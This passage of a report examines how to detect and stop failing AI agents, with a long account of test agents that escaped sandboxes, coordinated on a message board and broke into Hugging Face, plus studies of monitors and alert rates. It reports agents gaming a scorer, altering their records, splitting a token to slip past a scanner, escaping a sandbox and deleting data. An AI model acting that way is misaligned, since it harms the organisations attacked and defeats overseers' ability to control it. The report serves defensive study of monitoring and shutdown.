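| False stops per year | 12 | 61 |
| Cost of each false stop | $3,000 | About $15,300 |
| Share of the money the retailer would recover anyway | None | About 80% |

It is easy to overlook how long an incident would last without the controls. If the retailer's staff already watch refunds closely during office hours, they might notice a fault within the hour. The controls would then pay for themselves only at night and at weekends, and the retailer could consider switching the agent off at those times instead.

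An agent that handles 600 refunds an hour around the clock handles more than five million a year. If the monitor halted the agent over any single suspicious refund, it could wrongly flag only about one refund in 86,000 and still stay within 61 false stops a year. Waiting for several suspicious refunds in a row would cause fewer false stops but lengthen the time to detect.

Several inputs can also be wrong at once. Suppose the retailer has one incident a year, the agent sends 300 wrong refunds an hour, and the controls cause 24 false stops. Any one of these changes alone would leave the controls worth at least $55,000 a year, but together they reduce the saving to $45,800 and raise the cost of false stops to $72,000. The retailer would then be $26,200 worse off before paying for the controls.

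Anyone who presents the ordinary argument with a single impressive figure should therefore be ready to explain where the inputs came from. A retailer can measure some inputs before anything goes wrong. For example, it could run the monitor for a month without letting it halt the agent, and count how often the monitor would have done so by mistake. The frequency of real incidents is much harder to measure, and public records help little.

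### What incident databases miss

Two public collections of AI failures are the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both count each event once, whether it affects one small business or every ChatGPT user. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, for example, lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, with three reports attached. A rising total could mean more failures, more agents in use or more journalists writing about them. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks AI systems completed without trouble.

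The collections hold only a small part of what goes wrong. IBM's survey found an average of 54 incidents per respondent, or about 108,000 a year across all respondents, roughly 18,000 of them high severity. The AI Incident Database has numbered its incidents from the start of its history, and a case from April 2026 was only number 1469. The comparison is rough because IBM defined an incident broadly, but even if its figure were ten times too high, the database would contain only a modest fraction of one year's incidents. The programmer Herb Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears from companies whose agents have deleted live data or caused outages. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with the collections missing most failures.

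Entries can also preserve an early account that has since been corrected. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had posted that the rollback worked. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), dated three days after the deletion, records significant data loss, but Railway later recovered the data. The OECD marks both summaries as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat them as its official view. A researcher who used them to estimate how often people can undo an agent's damage would get both cases wrong.

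News reports have similar problems. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* says that Anthropic had instructed Claude to fill in forms without submitting them. According to Search Engine Journal, that instruction belonged to a different test, and the instructions in the police case didn't forbid submitting forms. Failing to follow an instruction calls for a different remedy than never having been given one. First-hand accounts are usually more accurate on details like this, but their writers have interests too. Crane was angry with his suppliers, and Railway had customers to reassure.

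Bias in which cases get reported probably makes a faster stop look less valuable than it is. Lemkin and Crane both posted dramatic stories on X, and an agent that deletes a company's database in nine seconds makes a better story than one that overpays refunds for a fortnight. Reported cases therefore probably include too many sudden losses, which a stop control can't prevent, and not enough of the slow losses that it can. Failures that staff halted within minutes are also likely to be missing because there is little to report, although those are the cases in which stop controls worked. On the other hand, newspapers prefer expensive failures, so an average loss calculated from press reports will usually be too high.

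The number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how hard it looks. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from other work with internet access, including the one that recorded the January incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. A company that kept no transcripts could have had the same four incidents and reported none. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because Anthropic deliberately made the search broad and many of the transcripts came from work that gave Claude no chance to break into anything.

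A company's own logs are therefore a better source for the formula than any public collection, provided the company records the same five facts for small incidents as for large ones. It should also record its false stops. Public databases are collections of harms, so there is little reason for them to include cases where someone stopped an agent unnecessarily, but in the retailer's case false stops cancelled about a fifth of the savings from the controls.

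## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and its two readings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Supporters of the ordinary argument and of the takeover argument both treat the incident as evidence. The incident is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and the main outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day. Its investigators were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

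### From a stray note to a break-in

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the agents in this case had no permission to use the internet or contact each other. But they could download software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, which could reach the internet. Many agents shared the same Artifactory login.

On 12 May an agent in a training run could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents were also using it to get onto the internet. On 26 June agents taking a security test gained administrator control of Artifactory, and late on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security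 incident on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July.

The test was ExploitGym, in which each task requires an agent to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. By the end of 8 July, agents had regained internet access and started a new message board in the rebuilt service. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main board over the next few days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

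OpenAI's first public statement (2026) described models going to extreme lengths to find solutions to the test. But METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. In a sample of 100 attackers, about 60 mainly wanted clues about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

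On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login tokens that users had exposed online and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July agents began extracting secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and at 16:07 UTC one of them ran its own commands there. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed it publicly on 16 July.

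OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI staff to ExploitGym agents inside OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### The chances to stop it

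| Date | What someone could have acted on | What happened next | Timing relative to the first commands run at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | The first note asking for a file | Nobody appears to have noticed | 60 days before |
| About 26 May | One team saw an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know its significance | 46 days before |
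| 27 June | An alert that on-call staff traced to ExploitGym | The staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Proof that someone had taken control of Artifactory | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing | 6 days before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents | 5 days after |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | 8 days after |

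The most important of these was 5 July. The responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that the service had been taken over, so they knew it was more than a crash. But they treated it mainly as an infrastructure weakness. They closed the routes they knew about, withdrew the shared login, replaced the service and told its developer about the flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not realise that a message board existed or why communication between agents mattered.

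OpenAI paused a number of tests while it made these repairs, so for a day or two it had the stop it needed. Restarting was the harmful decision, because it let the same research model back into the restored service. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the model had been in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that the model's training had rewarded improvised communication of this kind.

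The on-call staff on 27 June understood more than the leaders did on 5 July. They had linked the alert to ExploitGym and seen that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, so better detection would not have helped that day. They still advised against stopping. They needed a rule for what to do with their findings, and a way to make sure the people handling the next alert knew about them.

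The length of the delays depends on which date counts as the start of the failure. Counting from the first note, time to detect was about two weeks, since one team noticed the behaviour around 26 May, and time to decide was nearly eight weeks, since nobody ordered a lasting stop until 19 July. Counting from 8 July, when agents got back onto the internet, time to detect was eleven and a half days and time to decide was five and a half hours. If the second count is right, a monitor seems the most useful addition. If the first is right, OpenAI seems to have mostly needed someone with the authority and instructions to stop a test. The first count seems fairer, since the same behaviour ran through May, June and July.

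During the five and a half hours on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Hugging Face had locked the agents out six days earlier, so a quicker decision that afternoon would have protected OpenAI but not Hugging Face.

The attack had one large interruption, apparently accidental. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still had the stolen credentials, and early on 13 July they downloaded Hugging Face's source code.

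### The ordinary reading

One reading is that this was a badly run test, and Zee News quotes several academics who roughly agree. "OpenAI did this," said Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harms of algorithms. She recalled a computer glitch that cancelled hundreds of American Airlines flights, and asked people to imagine the airline excusing itself by saying the computer was smarter than its staff. Ollie Buckley of Loughborough University pointed out that human attackers also look for unexpected routes, and he wants companies to update their security practices instead of worrying about a "rogue AI". Constantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London sees the incident as a company losing control during its own capability testing. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, objects that calls for a big off switch distract from the unnecessary tools and credentials that companies give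 agents.

The technical findings support much of this. Agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a login to a service that had internet access and that they could all write to. Withdrawing the login was not enough, because even the minimal permissions for installing packages in the rebuilt service let an agent leave messages.

The tasks made things worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators think some are impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer they worked. They rarely gave up, and they had no approved way to stop and report that a task was broken.

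OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors it had deployed by late August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

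A day would have been enough if staff had responded as they did on 19 July, when they went from alert to stop in under six hours, but no help if they had responded as they did on 27 June. The claim also rests on a test that OpenAI ran after studying the incident and using what it learned to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. The claim is plausible, but it is not evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of failure equally early. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

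OpenAI had also left off protections that its customers' agents have, partly to measure the most the models could do. After the incident, it built a test of how often agents attack infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. With the software and standing instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get, that rate could fall more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction had applied in July, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700.

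Seven agents might still have been enough, since a single agent found the exposed logins. But the attack depended on hundreds of agents building on each other's discoveries, so a much smaller group would probably have got less far. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI found that the safeguards can achieve a hundredfold reduction, not that they always do. Still, the experiments suggest that much of the danger came from how OpenAI set up the test. A filter that blocked all hacking would have defeated the purpose of ExploitGym, but a monitor could have watched without interfering.

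Responsibility was unclear throughout. One team saw the behaviour in May, on-call staff investigated it in June, and other people handled the outage in July. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and it is writing clearer rules on who may stop a test and who may approve a restart.

### The takeover reading

The agents' reasoning is harder to explain by a badly run test. METR found strong evidence that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, and found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

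Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of warning a human. It found between three and six, and none of them gave a warning.

The agents also organised themselves, setting up mailboxes, dividing the work and agreeing on rules for pausing a shared project. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Before its budget ran out, the agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a far larger budget. Others volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the group could learn about the scorer.

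Many of the agents tried to hide what they had done. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful trials of this. The agents were almost always targeting the automated scorer. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but it found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. That makes the behaviour less sinister than it first sounds, although a person investigating the agents might well rely on the same records.

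Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in an essay that week. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. She worries that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company, though she was not forecasting a takeover that soon. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's security while staff hand over more of their work, until the agents effectively control the company and governments depend on its systems.

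Cotra's "more than 50%" is an impression on a scale nobody has defined. It mainly reflects motive and organisation: how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how willing they were to deceive. On those counts, the incident is a very large change from a single agent editing its own test file. She also says that these agents were not trying hard to be sneaky, which could be reassuring or could mean that a later group would be harder to catch. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

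### What the outside investigators could check

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the training runs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the removals did not matter to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

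METR had no access to the research model that drove the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. These agents made mistakes, and METR thought they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were studying. METR found no sign that they had lied, but could not rule this out.

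The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, since METR could trace nearly all of a random sample of messages to agents in its set of transcripts. METR's account of what the agents were trying to achieve is less certain. The evidence about missed chances to stop them comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has an interest in how those missed chances look. In its report, OpenAI is frank about several failures, but no outsider has checked why the on-call staff advised against stopping on 27 June, or who approved the restart on 7 July.

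### Which facts fit which reading

The ordinary reading better explains why nobody stopped the agents in time. On 27 June the staff understood what was happening and let the test continue. In the transcripts METR quotes, agents noted that their logins had stopped working when Hugging Face cut off access, and one decided to wait for the service to recover. OpenAI's chronology of 19 and 20 July records no agent trying to prevent the shutdown. Containment failed repeatedly, but interruption worked when people used it on all the agents involved.

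This reading explains less well how the failure grew. Knight Capital's faulty server did not spread its fault to the other seven. At OpenAI, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and within hours hundreds of others had dropped their own projects to join in. A company that estimates its risks by multiplying the number of agents by the chance that each one fails would have badly underestimated this loss, because the agents' failures were not independent. The takeover argument leads people to expect agents that work around obstacles and accept help from each other.

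The agents' return after the rebuild is consistent with both readings. Within two days of getting a clean service, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and each other. This could be an ordinary failure to roll back the model along with the service. It also shows that a habit, probably learned in training, survived a repair meant to remove its effects.

Some of the evidence fits the takeover argument badly. The argument predicts that an agent will avoid being stopped, but several of these agents knowingly ended their own runs to help the others. A group can persist without any member trying to survive, but this mechanism differs from the one in the coffee example, and a button that halts a single agent would not address it. The agents' aim was also very narrow. Hundreds of them broke into a company to improve their results on a test they could already have passed.

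Some of the agents read the board, judged that the others were hacking real infrastructure, and left without taking part. One agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first complied, although both were using a computer that agents had broken into.

Someone making the ordinary case for shutdown research can fairly use this incident to show the harm slow decisions can cause, but would be wrong to present it as a routine malfunction. The ordinary case assumes that most failing systems will not defeat their controls, whereas in this incident agents got around the network limits in May, June and July, before anyone had tried to switch them off.

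## Detecting misbehaviour while it can still be stopped

A detector helps people stop a failing agent only if it fires early enough for them to decide and for the agent to halt before most of the harm is done. Suppose an agent does most of its damage in 20 minutes, and its owner needs 15 minutes to decide and one to switch it off. The detector must then fire within the first four minutes. An alert after an hour may still help the owner repair the damage, but switching the agent off at that point will prevent little of it.

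The security company CrowdStrike has launched a "kill switch" for AI agents. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, compared the product to a brake, because the driver still has to know when to press it. Parnes said the hard part was "knowing which one to stop, in time". The retailer with the faulty refund agent had the same problem, since most of its savings came from noticing sooner. It can also be hard to tell which agent is at fault when many share a login, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

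### How quickly the harm arrives

Some failures take seconds, like the database deletion at PocketOS. Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar cases, in which its models deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal cluster and tried to alter the structure of a live database. A single command can do all the harm, so the check has to come before the command runs. A person could approve every command, but *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) points out that this person becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses an AI classifier for these approvals by default.

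Other failures take minutes or hours. The refund agent lost its owner about £20 a minute, and Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute. An automatic pause suits these cases because a program can act within seconds of an alert, even at night, and a person can review the pause later.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was asked to work on a public contest in training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. Pausing the model while it was still looking for a way out would have prevented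 the leak.

Human reviewers can be the main defence when harm builds up over days, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but they are usually too slow to intervene during a single agent's run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) examined 771 failed runs from a public benchmark and found that 61% ended within three steps of the original fault, while only 7% continued for nine steps or more. A person may still be able to prevent harm after a run ends by rejecting a wrong answer.

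*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which examined 95 failed multi-agent runs, is more encouraging about what a detector could find. Faults tended to enter early, and in most of the runs, using evidence already in the record would have stopped the failure. Faults were detected in a third of the runs, but detection never led to a response that removed the fault.

### Hard rules on tool calls

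A hard rule is a fixed condition that software tests whenever an agent makes a tool call. For example, a shop could forbid any refund larger than the price of the returned item. The test adds almost no delay or computation, and it can block the call before any harm occurs. Most of the expense is staff time spent writing and updating the rules.

Rules can also cover sequences of calls. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank transfer that needs a manager's approval. The paper's software detects the agent's request, waits 60 seconds for the approval and reports a violation if none arrives. This prevents the loss only if the bank holds the transfer until the check is finished.

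Wang and colleagues designed the system to miss some violations rather than halt legitimate work. If log entries arrive too far out of order, it may overlook a missing approval, but it should not report an approval as missing when it was given. This makes sense where false stops are expensive, but a company might rather halt some legitimate database deletions than miss a violation. The design also can't help if the rule itself is wrong. The team tested it on 1,000 synthetic scenarios, which is weak evidence about how it would perform in a working bank.

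Rules can detect failures that a check of the final outcome would miss. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five rules on customer-service agents in a simulated shop. Of 265 runs that the benchmark scored as successes, 21 broke at least one rule.

Rules are weak mainly because somebody has to anticipate the failure, and a capable agent may find a way around them. In another case from OpenAI, a scanner blocked a model from using a login token. The model split the token into two pieces and joined them when its program ran, so the scanner did not detect it. The model wrote in its comments that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so a monitor that read them could have caught the workaround.

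### Unusual rates, spending and access

An alarm on unusual activity doesn't require anyone to predict the exact fault. Suppose the refund shop normally sends five refunds an hour and sets an alarm to sound at 20. At 40 wrong refunds an hour, the alarm sounds after half an hour, when the shop has lost £600. A threshold of ten would halve the loss, but the alarm might then sound on every busy sale day.

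Alarms of this kind gave OpenAI two of its warnings about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the alert on 27 June came from a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections in turn, and the alert on 19 July came from unusual requests to an identity system. Both alerts were accurate, but they didn't show what the agents were trying to do, so staff had to investigate.

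More elaborate versions learn what normal work looks like. Dubey trained a monitor only on healthy runs and had it score how far each new step departed from the pattern it had learned. Scoring takes less than a millisecond per step. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures but flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. It was best at detecting agents stuck in loops. It was worst at detecting corrupted content, because an agent can process bad data in a normal way.

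Huang and colleagues instead trained a monitor on past runs labelled as successes or failures. In one telephone-support task, an agent kept repeating repairs without changing the phone's network setting. The monitor raised an alert at step 13, before the failure became apparent at step 20. When set to flag roughly 10% of successful runs, it caught 56% to 93% of failed ones, depending on the benchmark. Its first alerts came well before those of older methods, with lead scores of 0.15 to 0.39 compared with 0.03 to 0.12. A company with few recorded failures would have little data to train such a monitor.

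### Checks on results

Some faults are easier to recognise in an agent's results than in its activity. Dubey tested three checks for such faults, none of which needs an AI model. The first recomputes the agent's stated total from the data the agent received, the second verifies that the agent made every required tool call, and the third verifies that each tool's reply has a form the tool can produce.

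Recomputing totals caught 60% of failures, compared with 54% for the anomaly monitor, and adding the check for missing calls raised the share caught to 96%. Neither check flagged any of the 63 healthy runs. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in the same set of runs, which made the test too easy, so he then tried them unchanged on 120 new runs. Recomputing alone caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, again without a false alarm. This is strong evidence for tasks with a definite answer, such as adding up figures, but recomputing can't check tasks without one, such as replying to an upset customer.

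The check on tools' replies was the fastest. It flagged 218 runs with planted faults, 215 of them within one step of the fault, and none of the 1,825 healthy runs. But it caught fewer than half of the runs with corrupted data or loops, and none of the runs with other kinds of planted fault. A wrong number in the right format passes this check and can be caught only by comparing it with an outside source. Checking the result of a payment may also be too late, because the money has already gone.

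### AI monitors

An AI monitor can judge behaviour that nobody has written a rule for. It may read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Some monitors also inspect the model's internal activity, which requires access that a company renting a model usually lacks.

Results vary widely. Dubey found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It recognised all 21 cases of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted data. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a small Mistral model called 99% of runs failures, and its stated confidence separated bad runs from good ones no better than chance. Both models were weak by late 2026 standards, so these figures probably understate what the best monitors can do. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that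 its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the July incident.

Naagarajan and Streif had better results from inspecting internal activity. Their monitor gave a failed run a more suspicious score than a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for simply assuming that longer runs were worse. However, in most of the failures the agent gave up, and only 11% of 596 failures included a step that verifiably put the goal out of reach. Stopping an agent that has already given up achieves nothing, so the 79% is poor evidence that the monitor would catch a harmful action in time.

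Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but training can remove that advantage. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines models whose training rewarded unintended behaviour, and reports that monitors failed mostly by missing this behaviour when it occurred. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised two detection scores by only 0.09 and 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, because even a stronger monitor can't find a plan that the model never wrote down. The agents in the July incident were unusually open about their plans, and future agents may not be.

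### Reports from users and outsiders

Users and outsiders can report failures that every automatic check has missed, but their reports often arrive late because someone usually has to be harmed first. Crane noticed the PocketOS deletion within ten minutes, but people who receive too much money may never complain. An outsider may also not know whom to tell. Hugging Face locked the attacking agents out a week before OpenAI traced them to its own tests.

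*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends matching each report to the record of the run that caused it, then ranking reports by frequency and business impact. It also recommends that experts regularly inspect a sample of runs. Sampling helps find common faults but is slow to catch rare ones. If 10 of 100,000 daily runs go wrong and experts read 1,000 a day at random, they will find a bad one about every ten days.

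### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when failures are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and 10 go badly wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would flag 9 bad runs and about 1,000 good ones. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 84 hours of work every day.

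A more careful follow-up check can remove most of the false alerts. If it keeps 95% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, 59 alerts remain, of which about 8.6 are true. Reviewers could check all 59 in about five hours.

The assumed rates are fairly realistic. Anthropic's approval classifier for Claude Code also works in two stages, and gu-log (2026) summarises the company's tests of it. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. It therefore kept about 5% of the false alerts and 89% of the true ones, although 52 cases are too few to make the 89% figure precise.

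| | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| With the assumed follow-up check | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |
| With a follow-up check as good as Anthropic's | 8 | 47 | 15% |

The calculation assumes that the follow-up check's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. If both read the same reasoning and the agent leaves its plan out of it, both will miss the plan. A follow-up check that uses different evidence, such as the payment records, should therefore be more useful than another model reading the same text.

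A low error rate per tool call can add up to a high one over a whole run. If each call carried an independent 0.4% risk of a false alarm, an agent that makes 200 calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one. This is tolerable if the user can dismiss the alarm in a moment, but much less so if each alarm ends the run.

Even with the follow-up check, about six of every seven alerts are false. Automatically pausing on every alert would still be worthwhile if catching a bad run prevents more than about six times the harm a false pause causes. With the monitor alone, the threshold rises to about 111 times. Making the pause reversible is the easiest way to meet either condition, because a reviewer can then resume the agent with its work intact. Permanently ending a run destroys good work whenever the alert is false, so a person should usually make that decision.

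OpenAI built its monitor for long-running agents on this principle. The monitor follows the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may then let the agent continue. The early version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

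For less urgent failures, Naagarajan and Streif suggest using a monitor's scores to decide which runs a person reads first. When they set their monitor to flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alerts were real failures if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% were if 1% of runs failed. They warn that a company could use such a monitor to discard bad runs quietly, so they want the alerts kept in the audit record.

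### OpenAI's rules from August 2026

After the July incident, OpenAI put time limits on the steps between a suspicious action and a pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the technical report on the incident describe the procedure:

1. Inexpensive classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity.
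2. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces a concern.
3. The gravest alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
4. If those teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last rule changes what happens when people are unsure. Under it, the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false, which they couldn't have done because it was true. But the rule applies only to the gravest alerts, and a port sweep might not have counted as one.

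The limits allow about an hour between the first concern and the order to pause. That would have been quick enough to limit the break-in at Hugging Face, but not to stop a deletion that took nine seconds. The hour starts only when the monitoring system raises a concern, so a plan that the monitors miss for six weeks can run for that long before the limits apply.

The teams can handle only a few alerts this way. If all 59 alerts in the worked example paged them and each took the full half hour, each team would need more than 29 hours a day. But a stricter threshold for paging would leave more real failures in the slower queue.

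A page may go unanswered. In late August, OpenAI was still building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the paged staff didn't respond within a short time. Without it, the evaluation keeps running after a missed page, as if staff had decided to continue it. An automatic pause would be safer for most tests, which can resume later.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though the share varies greatly between tasks. It requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to all other tool use by Astra, a more capable model, after concluding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. A company with a simple refund agent could get most of the benefit from a few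 rules and result checks, using a tiny fraction of that computing power.

### Testing a detector

Planted faults are the most direct test because the tester knows exactly when each one began and can measure the delay before it is detected. A company could, for example, give a test copy of its refund agent a wrong policy and time how long the alarm takes to go off. But planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. Dubey also collected 11 natural failures. Monitors that did well on planted faults caught only one of three fabricated answers and ranked the natural failures no better than chance. A few lines of code that checked for a missing final answer caught all seven runs in which the agent had silently given up.

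Small tests can also be falsely reassuring. A detector that raises no false alarms in 63 healthy runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 5%, at the 95% confidence level. At 100,000 healthy runs a day, that would mean almost 5,000 false alarms daily. Even a detector with no false alarms in 1,825 runs could still raise about 160 a day. A trial on live work, like the one the retailer could run with its monitor, would narrow this range.

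Replaying past incidents tests a detector against real failures. OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. That rating seems too low, since a similar command might succeed next time.

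An agent may also behave differently when a test is repeated. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) note in *When the Playbook Breaks* that the same malicious prompt can succeed in one session and fail in the next, so they advise investigators to reconstruct events from logs. A company that kept the prompts, outputs and tool calls can also test a new monitor on exactly the same behaviour. Logs can't show what the agent would have done after a pause, so they don't replace live tests. Meghnagi and colleagues also recommend rehearsing a realistic incident with staff and tracking the average time to detect each kind of incident.

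A detector that passes these tests can stop working when the model changes. Dubey set up a monitor for one model and moved it to another doing the same task. The monitor then flagged 75% of healthy runs and was barely better than guessing at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 89% of the time. A change outside the agent can also stop a detector from working. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the customer, a monitor that read the conversation's text fell from 80% to 55% on the same measure.

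Companies therefore need to repeat the planted faults whenever they change the model, its tools or its instructions. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work, and tripwires, which are decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. Recalibrating a monitor can take little time and data. Dubey's monitor takes 1.7 seconds to fit, and Naagarajan and Streif's stayed stable with as few as five successful runs. But someone has to confirm that those runs succeeded, which is difficult when the failures are silent.

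## Stopping a running system

Once an alert reaches someone who can act on it, that person has to choose how much to stop. The owner of the refund agent could block a single refund, cut the agent off from the payment system or switch it off. A company with thousands of agents could halt all of them or withdraw the model they run on.

| Stop | What it ends | What may continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
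| Refuse a tool call | One action | The agent, which may try another way | A shop's software blocks a refund larger than the item's price |
| Revoke credentials | Access to a service | The agent, with whatever other access it has | OpenAI withdrew the shared login to Artifactory in July 2026 |
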